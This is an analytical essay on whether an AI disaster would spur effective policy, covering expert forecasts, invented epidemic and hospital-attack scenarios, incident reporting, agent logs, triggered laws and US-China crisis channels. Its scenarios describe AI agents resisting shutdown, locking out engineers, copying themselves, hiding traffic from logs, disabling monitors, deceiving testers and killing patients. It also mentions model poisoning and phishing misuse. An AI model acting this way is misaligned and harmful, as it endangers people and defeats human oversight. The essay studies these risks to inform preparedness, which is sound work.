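Surveys suggest that an AI disaster of some kind is likely, though they disagree about how soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. If such an event happened, experts thought there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, which implies a chance of about 16 percent by then. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential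 for catastrophe* (2026) reported on a more alarming survey. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion of losses. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

The risks overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the two surveys are still hard to reconcile.

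It is hard for an event to be both likely and unexpected, unless experts expect something the public does not. Members of the public gave the Forecasting Research Institute's disaster only a 35 percent chance, which is some sign of such a gap. But the sources forecasters named most often were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, and people have been hearing about cyberattacks for years.

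### Petrol queues and power cuts

The researchers' best evidence about what makes an event visceral comes from comparing the cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid with the one on Colonial Pipeline. The 2015 attack on Ukraine compromised three electricity companies, and a second in 2016 briefly took a substation near Kyiv offline, although the attackers had intended longer-lasting damage. Both were technically sophisticated, but they made far less of an impression than the pipeline shutdown, which led to panic buying and higher fuel prices.

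The researchers conclude that visible disruption of daily life matters more than technical sophistication or physical damage. That seems right, but the two cases also differ in other ways. The Ukrainian power cuts ended within hours, and the people who lost power were not American voters. Colonial Pipeline may have been important in Washington partly because the victims were American.

If disruption to daily life attracts the most attention, the incident that changes policy may not be the one that reveals the most danger. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that the media cover some viral, low-severity incidents too much, and suggests automated tools to flag such incidents for policymakers. A chatbot that insults a celebrity could get more coverage than a model that hides its abilities from testers.

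### Getting used to harm

People can also get used to a danger that grows slowly. Small drones have hunted soldiers in Ukraine since 2024. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, and Ukraine's defence ministry counted nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first three months of that year. A decade ago any of this would have sounded like a film about killer robots, but newspapers covered it as defence industry news.

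Gradual harm can affect many people without a single event that prompts a response. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests a scheme for deciding which AI incidents countries should report to one another. One of its ten test cases is OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The case had no single triggering event, but it would still qualify for escalation under the scheme.

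Loss of control might also arrive gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes how a model might first withhold information, then mislead people, and only later act against their intentions, while seeming normal most of the time. Each step would be a little worse than the last, so people might no longer be shocked by the time the behavior became dangerous.

Even when harm builds slowly, its discovery can be a sudden event that prompts regulation. In 1974 scientists proposed that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer. The chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation for ten years while the damage slowly continued. In 1985 scientists announced a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to phase out the chemicals. An audit could have the same effect for AI if it found that agents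 in a thousand companies had been hiding their mistakes for a year.

Near misses are less reliable as warnings, because people can take them as reassurance. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* gives the example of people who hear how often the Cold War nearly became a nuclear war and conclude that the danger was exaggerated, since no war happened. According to the same post, an early AI attempt at harm would probably look amateurish, which would make it easy to dismiss.

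### Pandemics, armies and power stations

An AI-assisted pandemic might meet only some of the criteria. It would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but people might never attribute it to AI. Even an ordinary pandemic's origin can stay unknown for a century, as with the 1918 influenza. An AI company might find the attacker's questions in its records, but it may have kept them only if its safeguards had flagged the conversation as dangerous, and safeguards that worked that well might have stopped the attacker. A company that found the questions would also have a strong reason not to disclose them.

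A pandemic might cause little backlash against AI, since AI would probably help develop the vaccine. A severe one could also keep governments too busy to regulate AI while the labs continued working almost as usual.

Military uses of AI are less likely to serve as warnings. Much of the evidence is secret, armies have adopted AI gradually, and sceptical officers tend to accept it once they have used it. Ukraine's general staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30 percent, so a public that saw machines fighting might demand more machines. The researchers think a sudden improvement in drone software could alarm defence officials, for example if one upgraded drone could beat ten older ones. But most of those officials would want the software for themselves. International reporting might not help, because the Israeli army's reported use of AI to choose targets would fall outside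 the escalation scheme's scope.

If a police force used armed robots against a crowd, people might be furious with the police and the robots' manufacturer but never think to blame the lab whose research made the robots possible.

Attacks on infrastructure are easier to attribute to AI. When hackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, how quickly they changed their code showed that they were using AI. Such attacks are also visceral, almost by definition, but few people would be surprised by one unless it did exceptional damage or AI played an unexpectedly large part. Companies would offer AI as the best defence, and if a hostile state attacked during a crisis, people would be angry with that state. The researchers concede that repeated, severe attacks could eventually make the public doubt that AI defences work.

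They conclude that there may well never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response, and that nobody should wait for one. But they did not apply the criteria in detail to an AI system that escapes human control, leaving that for future work. Their conclusion is therefore less general than it sounds, because such an escape is the disaster most likely to teach people about losing control.

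It also depends on what the researchers count as adequate. They support an immediate halt to frontier development and judge a warning shot by whether it would lead to effective action against superintelligence. Barnett and Scher, who also favour a halt, define it as a global moratorium lasting until the field has good reason to think it can safely continue, which could take decades. A licensing law or a six-month pause would fall far short of that standard.

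The test for $\Delta$ is much easier to pass, because even a slight fall in existential risk counts. Under the researchers' criteria, money for vaccines and air filters after a pandemic is mainly a distraction from restraint. For someone more worried about engineered diseases, that money is a large part of the benefit. So many disasters could reduce the risk even if none would lead to a halt.

### Who did it, and who died

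Whether people turn against AI development could depend on several facts that the eight criteria cover only indirectly. One is whether misuse or misalignment caused the incident. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a database that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them (57 percent) to malicious actors. Misuse therefore seems to be the more familiar explanation, and blaming it would tend to lead to rules about customers and criminals.

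The 2023 forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues collected suggest that worried experts would also learn less from a cyberattack than from an incident involving power-seeking AI. On a question about AI and cyberattacks, their median forecast of existential catastrophe was 21 percent whether the event happened or not. On a question about power-seeking AI and shutdown, it was 30 percent if the event happened and about 18 percent if it didn't. If even the experts don't see a danger in the event, a government is unlikely to respond to that danger.

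The AI system's country of origin matters because a government can investigate and regulate a domestic company. If the system is foreign, the government can do little except complain, impose sanctions or try to get ahead in AI, which makes racing more likely.

It also matters whether the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run a copy. The Commerce Department could get Fable 5 taken offline within hours because Anthropic controlled the computers it ran on, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. No company would have records of what the attacker asked, either. Barnett and Scher expect the open release of very capable models to drastically increase the danger from malicious actors, so banning such releases after an attack could do real good. The ban wouldn't address a more capable model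 inside a lab, and labs that keep their weights secret would welcome a ban on open competitors.

Who responds depends partly on who is harmed. Chernobyl led to treaties because its radiation crossed borders, while the harm from Three Mile Island stayed in one country and no treaty followed. But harm across borders isn't enough if the cause is unclear, as the argument over the origin of COVID-19 showed. Politicians may also find it easier to ignore deaths among foreign soldiers than among patients in their own districts.

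More deaths make restraint on AI more likely, but only up to a point. A disaster that kills three people may not hold attention for a week, but one that kills 300 probably will. Beyond that, extra deaths add less attention and more disruption, until officials have no time for anything except hospitals, food and public order. The 85-country study of natural disasters contains no evidence that more severe disasters lead to more preparation. Several hundred deaths with an undisputed cause could therefore lead to more restraint on AI than a million deaths with a disputed one.

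### An epidemic and a hospital attack

Two imaginary disasters show how these features combine. In the first, a new virus kills 200,000 people in 30 countries over eight months. Police find that a member of an extremist group had asked an AI model about viruses, but he had also studied microbiology, and some scientists think the virus came from a farm. One of the real cases in the escalation study is similarly unclear, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and the accused already knew some toxicology.

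In the second, an agent at an American lab breaks into a hospital chain's network to use its computers. When engineers try to shut it down, it locks their accounts and copies itself to other machines. They stop it after six days, by which time 400 patients have died. The lab and the hospitals have complete logs. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) would class the incident as a "bounded" loss of control.

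The table shows which forecast each feature makes more likely.

| Feature | Epidemic | Hospital attack |
|---|---|---|
| Impression | People fear the virus: misdirected rules | People fear the agent: restraint |
| Speed | Builds up over months: little change | Over in six days: restraint |
| Surprise | Familiar after COVID-19: little change | The agent fought its engineers: restraint |
| AI's role | Disputed: little change | Recorded in logs: restraint |
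| Backlash | AI helps make the vaccine: misdirected rules | Companies sell AI security: misdirected rules |
| Cause | Possible misuse: misdirected rules | Misalignment: restraint |
| Developer | Unknown, perhaps foreign: racing | American: restraint or state takeover |
| Weights | Perhaps public: misdirected rules | Secret: restraint |
| Victims | In 30 countries that blame each other: racing | In one country: restraint that may stop at its borders |
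| Deaths | Enough to overwhelm governments: little change | Enough to hold attention: restraint |

The hospital attack looks far more likely to produce restraint, but the case is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that people may imagine different things when they hear that an AI resisted shutdown. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous pictures a system defying a government, while a sceptic pictures something harmless that only technically meets the definition. So the details in the logs would matter a great deal. Evidence that the agent sometimes wrote insecure code would prove very little, but if it had planted a fault in the hospital's network to keep its own traffic out of the records, that would be much harder to explain as a bug.

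We can put rough numbers on the comparison by keeping the multipliers from the worked example and changing only the probabilities, all of which are guesses. The last row supposes that the agent came from a Chinese lab.

| Disaster | Restraint | Misdirected rules | Racing and takeover | Little change | Existential risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 10% | 55% | 15% | 20% | 10.1% |
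| Hospital attack, American agent | 40% | 35% | 15% | 10% | 8.6% |
| Hospital attack, Chinese agent | 20% | 30% | 40% | 10% | 10.6% |

Against the 10 percent baseline, the American agent's attack is a security factor and the other two disasters are risk factors. The sign of $\Delta$ would depend on where the agent's developer was based, even if the agent did the same things to the same patients. If the restraint after the American agent's attack applied only to American labs, with the multiplier of 0.7 from the earlier example, the risk would be 9.4 percent, still below the baseline.

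The epidemic's effect on the total depends heavily on what its misdirected rules do. If they included enough spending on resilience to halve the risk from misuse, their multiplier would be 0.85 and the total would fall to about 9.3 percent. The epidemic would then be a security factor even though hardly anyone had restrained AI.

### What would people know in the first week?

Within days, officials would know roughly how many people had died, where they lived and which services had failed. They would usually have a suspect too, though perhaps the wrong one. They would need longer to find out whether AI was involved, and longer still to learn whether someone had told it to do harm.

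The Hugging Face breach shows how slow that can be even when nearly everything an attacker did is on a computer. MINT Lab's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes the outside review by METR and Redwood Research, which covered 1.2 million cache entries and about 1,300 very long transcripts. The reviewers used AI agents to help with the analysis, but the agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were overconfident. The reviewers made some major findings only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. After the hospital attack, investigators would also depend on the lab for data, and its lawyers might advise it to hand over as little as possible.

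Even good logs may not show who was responsible. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that it can be unclear whether to attribute an incident to the AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer. It also warns that someone who wanted to keep restrictions on AI in place could deliberately cause incidents. A rival company or a hostile state could stage one for other reasons, and officials might not discover this until after they had acted.

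Evidence of a foreign government's role often comes from outside the AI system. In another of the escalation study's cases, a network of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence had planted propaganda for AI models to learn from. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors identified the operation, which the AI companies' system records had not revealed. Identifying an operation like this can take months, far longer than Congress took to pass the Patriot Act.

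Early policy will therefore depend mostly on the death toll, the disruption and whom people suspect, although the cause matters more for existential risk. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that the response to an escaped system should still work when detection and verification are poor. In the hospital case, engineers could isolate the infected machines and the lab could suspend the model before anyone knew why the agent had attacked. During the first week of the epidemic, doctors might know only that several patients had an unusual pneumonia, and nobody would have reason to ask an AI company for its records.

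## What could be settled beforehand so that the response helps?

Officials who must act in the first week, before they know the cause, will probably use measures that somebody has already drafted. Kefauver's drug bill and the AI Kill Switch Act both predated the events that made them newsworthy, and some officials wanted a war with Iraq before the September 11 attacks, which they then used to argue for it.

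Preparation helps most when the response could go either way, because it would make little difference if governments were sure to respond well or sure to respond badly. In the worked example, the outcome is finely balanced. Moving ten percentage points of probability from misdirected rules to effective restraint would lower existential risk after a disaster from 9.75 to 9.25 percent. Moving them from racing and state takeover instead would lower it to 8.85 percent.

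These preparations help only if a disaster happens. Experts' forecasts imply a 16 percent chance of one by 2031, so preparations that would lower existential risk by half a percentage point after a disaster lower it by about 0.08 points on average. That is still about eight times Ord's estimate of the existential risk from all natural hazards over a century, and most of the work is legal drafting and training officials.

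| Preparation | Failure it would mainly prevent |
|---|---|
| Incident regime | Misdirected rules |
| Independent investigation and preserved records | Wrongful blame |
| Drafted laws with triggers | Delay and hasty takeover |
| Public predictions and commitments | Misdirected rules and delay |
| Crisis channel between the United States and China | Wrongful blame |
| Cost estimates for hypothetical disasters | Delay |

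### Duties before, during and after an incident

An incident regime is a set of legal rules on what a company must report, how quickly, and what happens next. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) sets out a detailed one for AI. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk, with test results supporting each claim. An incident would be any event that weakens one of the claims. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a programmer without security training to attack critical infrastructure, then catches someone using it to attack an electricity substation. The developer would have to report the attack even if it didn't cut off any power.

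The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" death or other serious harm. This definition includes near misses, but Ortega points out that a lab may have no expert on call who can judge what is plausible at, say, a water treatment plant. Comparing the event with a list of claims is quicker than judging what it could plausibly lead to.

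The developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency, compared with 15 days under the AI Kill Switch Act. The agency would coordinate any emergency response. Once the danger had passed, it could demand logs and access to the model to find the root cause, and then order every relevant developer to change its procedures.

Ortega borrows these duties from three industries in which an accident could kill thousands:

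- **Nuclear power.** In 2024 an American utility reported that a plant's secondary containment had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown. Since Three Mile Island, every plant has had at least two government inspectors on site.
- **Biological research.** Laboratories must report within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, even if nobody falls ill. Inspectors can visit laboratories that hold certain dangerous organisms without warning.
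- **Aviation.** The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't make rules, which is the job of the Federal Aviation Administration.

Aviation also shows that a good investigation can lead to a questionable rule. After Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed in 2009, the minimum experience for co-pilots rose from 190 flying hours to 1,500, although both pilots on that flight had more than 2,000.

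Ortega's worked example could end the same way. A criminal tricks a model into writing convincing emails to employees of an electricity grid, hoping to get into the grid's systems. The developer reports this after six hours, the agency warns the grid, and investigators later identify the trick. The agency then orders developers to test their models against similar tricks and to plan for fraudulent emails. These orders are sensible but would do nothing about a model with the wrong goals.

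An incident regime would prevent misdirected rules only if developers also had to make claims about loss of control, for example that a model doesn't hide its abilities or tamper with its monitoring. An agent that switched off a monitor would then trigger an investigation into how the developer trained it, even if nobody was harmed.

The proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed most of the July breach, though Ortega notes that companies could write such cases for internal models too. Developers would also have a reason to make as few claims as possible. To counter this, he suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on some broad claims.

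### Finding the cause quickly

In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, describes how an investigation might come too late. In her scenario, an AI system that runs intensive-care machines calculates that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead, and kills several thousand of them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and a grieving family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

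Better records would shorten that delay. A law could require labs to log what their agents do, in storage that the agents can't alter, much as airliners carry crash-proof recorders. Labs would have to keep the logs for a long time. Anthropic took 11 months to notice the gap in its filter for chemical and biological misuse, so six months of records might not have been enough. The law could also forbid labs from deleting any records once a serious incident is discovered.

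The main drawback of keeping records is the loss of privacy. More than a billion people use AI, and a permanent archive of their conversations would tempt thieves and governments. A reasonable compromise would be to keep records of agents' actions for a year and ordinary chats for less time, and to require a court order to read either. This would work better for the hospital attack than for the epidemic, where the important evidence might be questions one man asked two years earlier, which would already have been deleted.

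The investigators shouldn't work for the lab or for the agency that approved the model, since a careless approval might be one of the causes. Their instructions matter as much as their independence, because if the law required them to find out why the system behaved as it did and whether other models could do the same, they would be less likely to stop once they had found an unpatched computer. After a week, they could also publish what they did and didn't know, before politicians had committed themselves to a culprit.

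### Laws that wait for a trigger

A legislature can pass a law now that takes effect only when something specific happens. *Radical Optionality* argues more generally that governments can "prepare to regulate" by building capable institutions and giving them flexible powers and access to information. It expects the burden on AI companies to be negligible. That seems optimistic, since a power to halt a lab could worry investors even if nobody had used it. Barnett and Scher go further and want to build an "Off Switch", the legal, technical and institutional means to stop frontier AI development everywhere. They argue that even people who see no need for a halt should want humanity to be able to carry one out.

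Preparing beforehand helps mainly by making the response faster. In the earlier example with an uncertain deadline, a lag of 14 months left existential risk after a disaster at about 10.1 percent. If a standby law cut the lag to one month, restraint would arrive in time in 47 cases out of 48, and the risk would be about 9.8 percent. On those numbers, the shorter lag would turn the disaster from a risk factor into a security factor.

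Choosing the trigger is the hard part. A threshold of fifty deaths is easy to verify, but it is met only after people have died. A trigger based on behaviour, such as a model copying itself out of a lab, could work earlier but would leave more room for argument. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 to show that planning around an unmistakable sign of attack can have dire consequences.

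A sensitive trigger has costs as well. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 alarming incidents involve a model with dangerous aims, and that a trigger catches 90 percent of those but also goes off in 10 percent of the others. The share of alarms that are real is then

$$\frac{18}{18 + 98} \approx 16\%$$

so about five alarms in six would be false. There is some evidence that people handle this trade-off badly. In a laboratory experiment, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, found that when the danger was unlikely, people didn't lower what they would pay for a warning enough as false alarms became more costly. Legislators might likewise write a trigger that goes off too easily.

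The first step could be designed to cause little disruption and be reversible. The trigger could suspend one model for two weeks and start an outside investigation, while an industry-wide halt would require a second finding from the investigators.

A drafted law could also make a hasty takeover less likely, because a president who wanted to act at once could sign it instead. The law could make emergency powers expire after 90 days unless Congress renewed them, and assign inspections to a regulator outside the chain of command. Leaders could still ignore it and use older emergency powers, but they would have to explain why.

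### Saying in advance what would count

People could also negotiate agreements beforehand that everyone would treat a particular event as a tipping point for action if it happened, as *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests. Such an agreement might limit the usual argument after a disaster about how to interpret it.

Any agreement made beforehand needs to be specific. According to Elmore, AI safety researchers had all agreed that catching a model in deceptive alignment, where it pretends to share its developers' aims, would be a reason to shut everything down. When an Anthropic experiment produced something like this, they argued about whether it was what they had meant, and the opportunity for a shutdown passed. Elmore probably overstates how many researchers had agreed, but the argument did happen.

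A useful commitment would specify what finding triggers it, who judges whether that has happened, and what the lab must then do. A lab might promise to stop training larger models if an outside evaluator found that one of its models had copied itself to another company's computers without instructions, and not to resume until the evaluator was satisfied with the repairs. OpenAI's promise to halt at "critical" hacking abilities specified a threshold and an action, but left OpenAI to judge whether the threshold had been reached.

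It is easier to get people to predict what would change their views than to promise how they will respond. A senator who thinks loss of control is science fiction could say in advance what would change her mind, and a campaigner could say what would make him less worried. These statements wouldn't be binding, but voters and journalists could later hold them to what they said. Asking would also reveal who can't name any evidence that would change their mind.

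### A call that somebody answers

The United States and China began preparing in September, when they agreed to the incident channel. They also agreed then to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* quotes Bessent saying the wider AI dialogue is meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

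Chinese researchers have the same worry as Bessent. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that governments may become more likely to mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous. An article in Lawfare adds that a hotline lets the two countries work on safety without immediately having to discuss export controls on chips.

A hotline can prevent wrongful blame only if the person who answers can understand the message. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which predates the September agreement, found the existing hotlines lacking in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, support from the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". Godek and Elmgren,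 in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings on a narrow set of topics, drawing on the two countries' military talks on safety at sea.

The two governments could settle the contents of the first message now. It might include the lab's name, the time its agent escaped and the network addresses the agent was attacking from. The other side could check those details against its own records, which matters because a country that had attacked deliberately would also want to call it an accident. Each government would dislike telling a rival about its weaknesses, so they should rehearse the exchange a few times with invented incidents.

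### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

Most of these preparations need some idea of what might go wrong, and the past is a poor guide. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. To counter this, it proposes writing catastrophe scenarios systematically and having underwriters estimate the losses.

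The US government already does this for terrorism. After the September 11 attacks, Congress created a programme in which insurers must offer businesses cover against terrorism and the Treasury pays most of the losses above a certain threshold. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) explains the programme's annual "data call", in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and insurers estimate what they and the government would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Taking part has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90 percent respond. The estimated losses from one imaginary attack on nuclear plants totalled more than $240 billion.

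Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. Research organisations such as RAND already run war games about losing control of AI, but these don't produce systematic estimates of the losses. A published estimate could help a minister justify precautions before anyone had died, and writing the scenario might reveal a cheap precaution.

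An AI disaster could be far larger than a terrorist attack and could set off other disasters, so insurers' estimates might be very poor. Carpenter and colleagues reply that insurers already estimate losses from epidemics and cyberattacks, whatever their cause, and that terrorism also looked uninsurable in 2001. They expect underwriters to calm some fears by giving less weight to implausible stories.

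That last benefit could also be a drawback, because insurers estimate only insured losses, which exclude the permanent loss of humanity's future. A programme that relied on their figures could direct money towards blackouts and away from loss of control. At one scenario a year, the Treasury would also finish only two before the 2028 deadline used earlier. Running several a year, including one in which an agent resists shutdown, would be more useful and still cheap.

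### Is this a way of hoping for a disaster?

Someone who spends years drafting a bill that can pass only after a disaster has a reason to want the disaster. Elmore says she will never hope for one, because her work is meant to prevent disasters. A reply to her post suggests hoping instead for a "window of opportunity", a time when people are unusually attentive for whatever reason. Jacob Coxon's resignation, for example, got people's attention without a disaster.

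It would be much worse to let a small disaster happen in the hope of preventing a large one, for instance by keeping quiet about a flaw. That would wrong the people it killed. It would also be a bad gamble, because small changes in the worked example's assumptions make the disaster raise existential risk instead of lowering it. If people found out about the silence, they would stop trusting those responsible. A lab that stops an agent just before it disables a hospital network can publish the logs, which gives everyone much of the warning without the deaths.

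Researchers are more often tempted to exaggerate. One who thinks extinction is likely may feel justified in presenting an ambiguous experiment as proof, or may do it without noticing. Critics will find the weak point, and the next warning will get less attention even if it is sound. Making predictions before the experiment also helps here, because a researcher who has said which result would be alarming can't easily present a different one as alarming.

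*If Anyone Builds It* argues that clear warnings are unlikely and that future signs will help more if people start preparing now. That is a reason for researchers to speak before the evidence is overwhelming, even though waiting would protect their credibility. It makes sense to have a low threshold for telling a regulator about an odd result, since a confidential report that proves unimportant does little harm, and a higher one for telling the public that a catastrophe is near.

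People can prepare for a disaster without wanting one, as hospitals do when they store blood for train crashes. Many of these preparations would also make a disaster less likely or less severe, because near-miss reports expose faults early and a 24-hour deadline brings help sooner. Anyone who finds a flaw that could cause a disaster should still report it the same day, even if fixing it means their own bill never passes.
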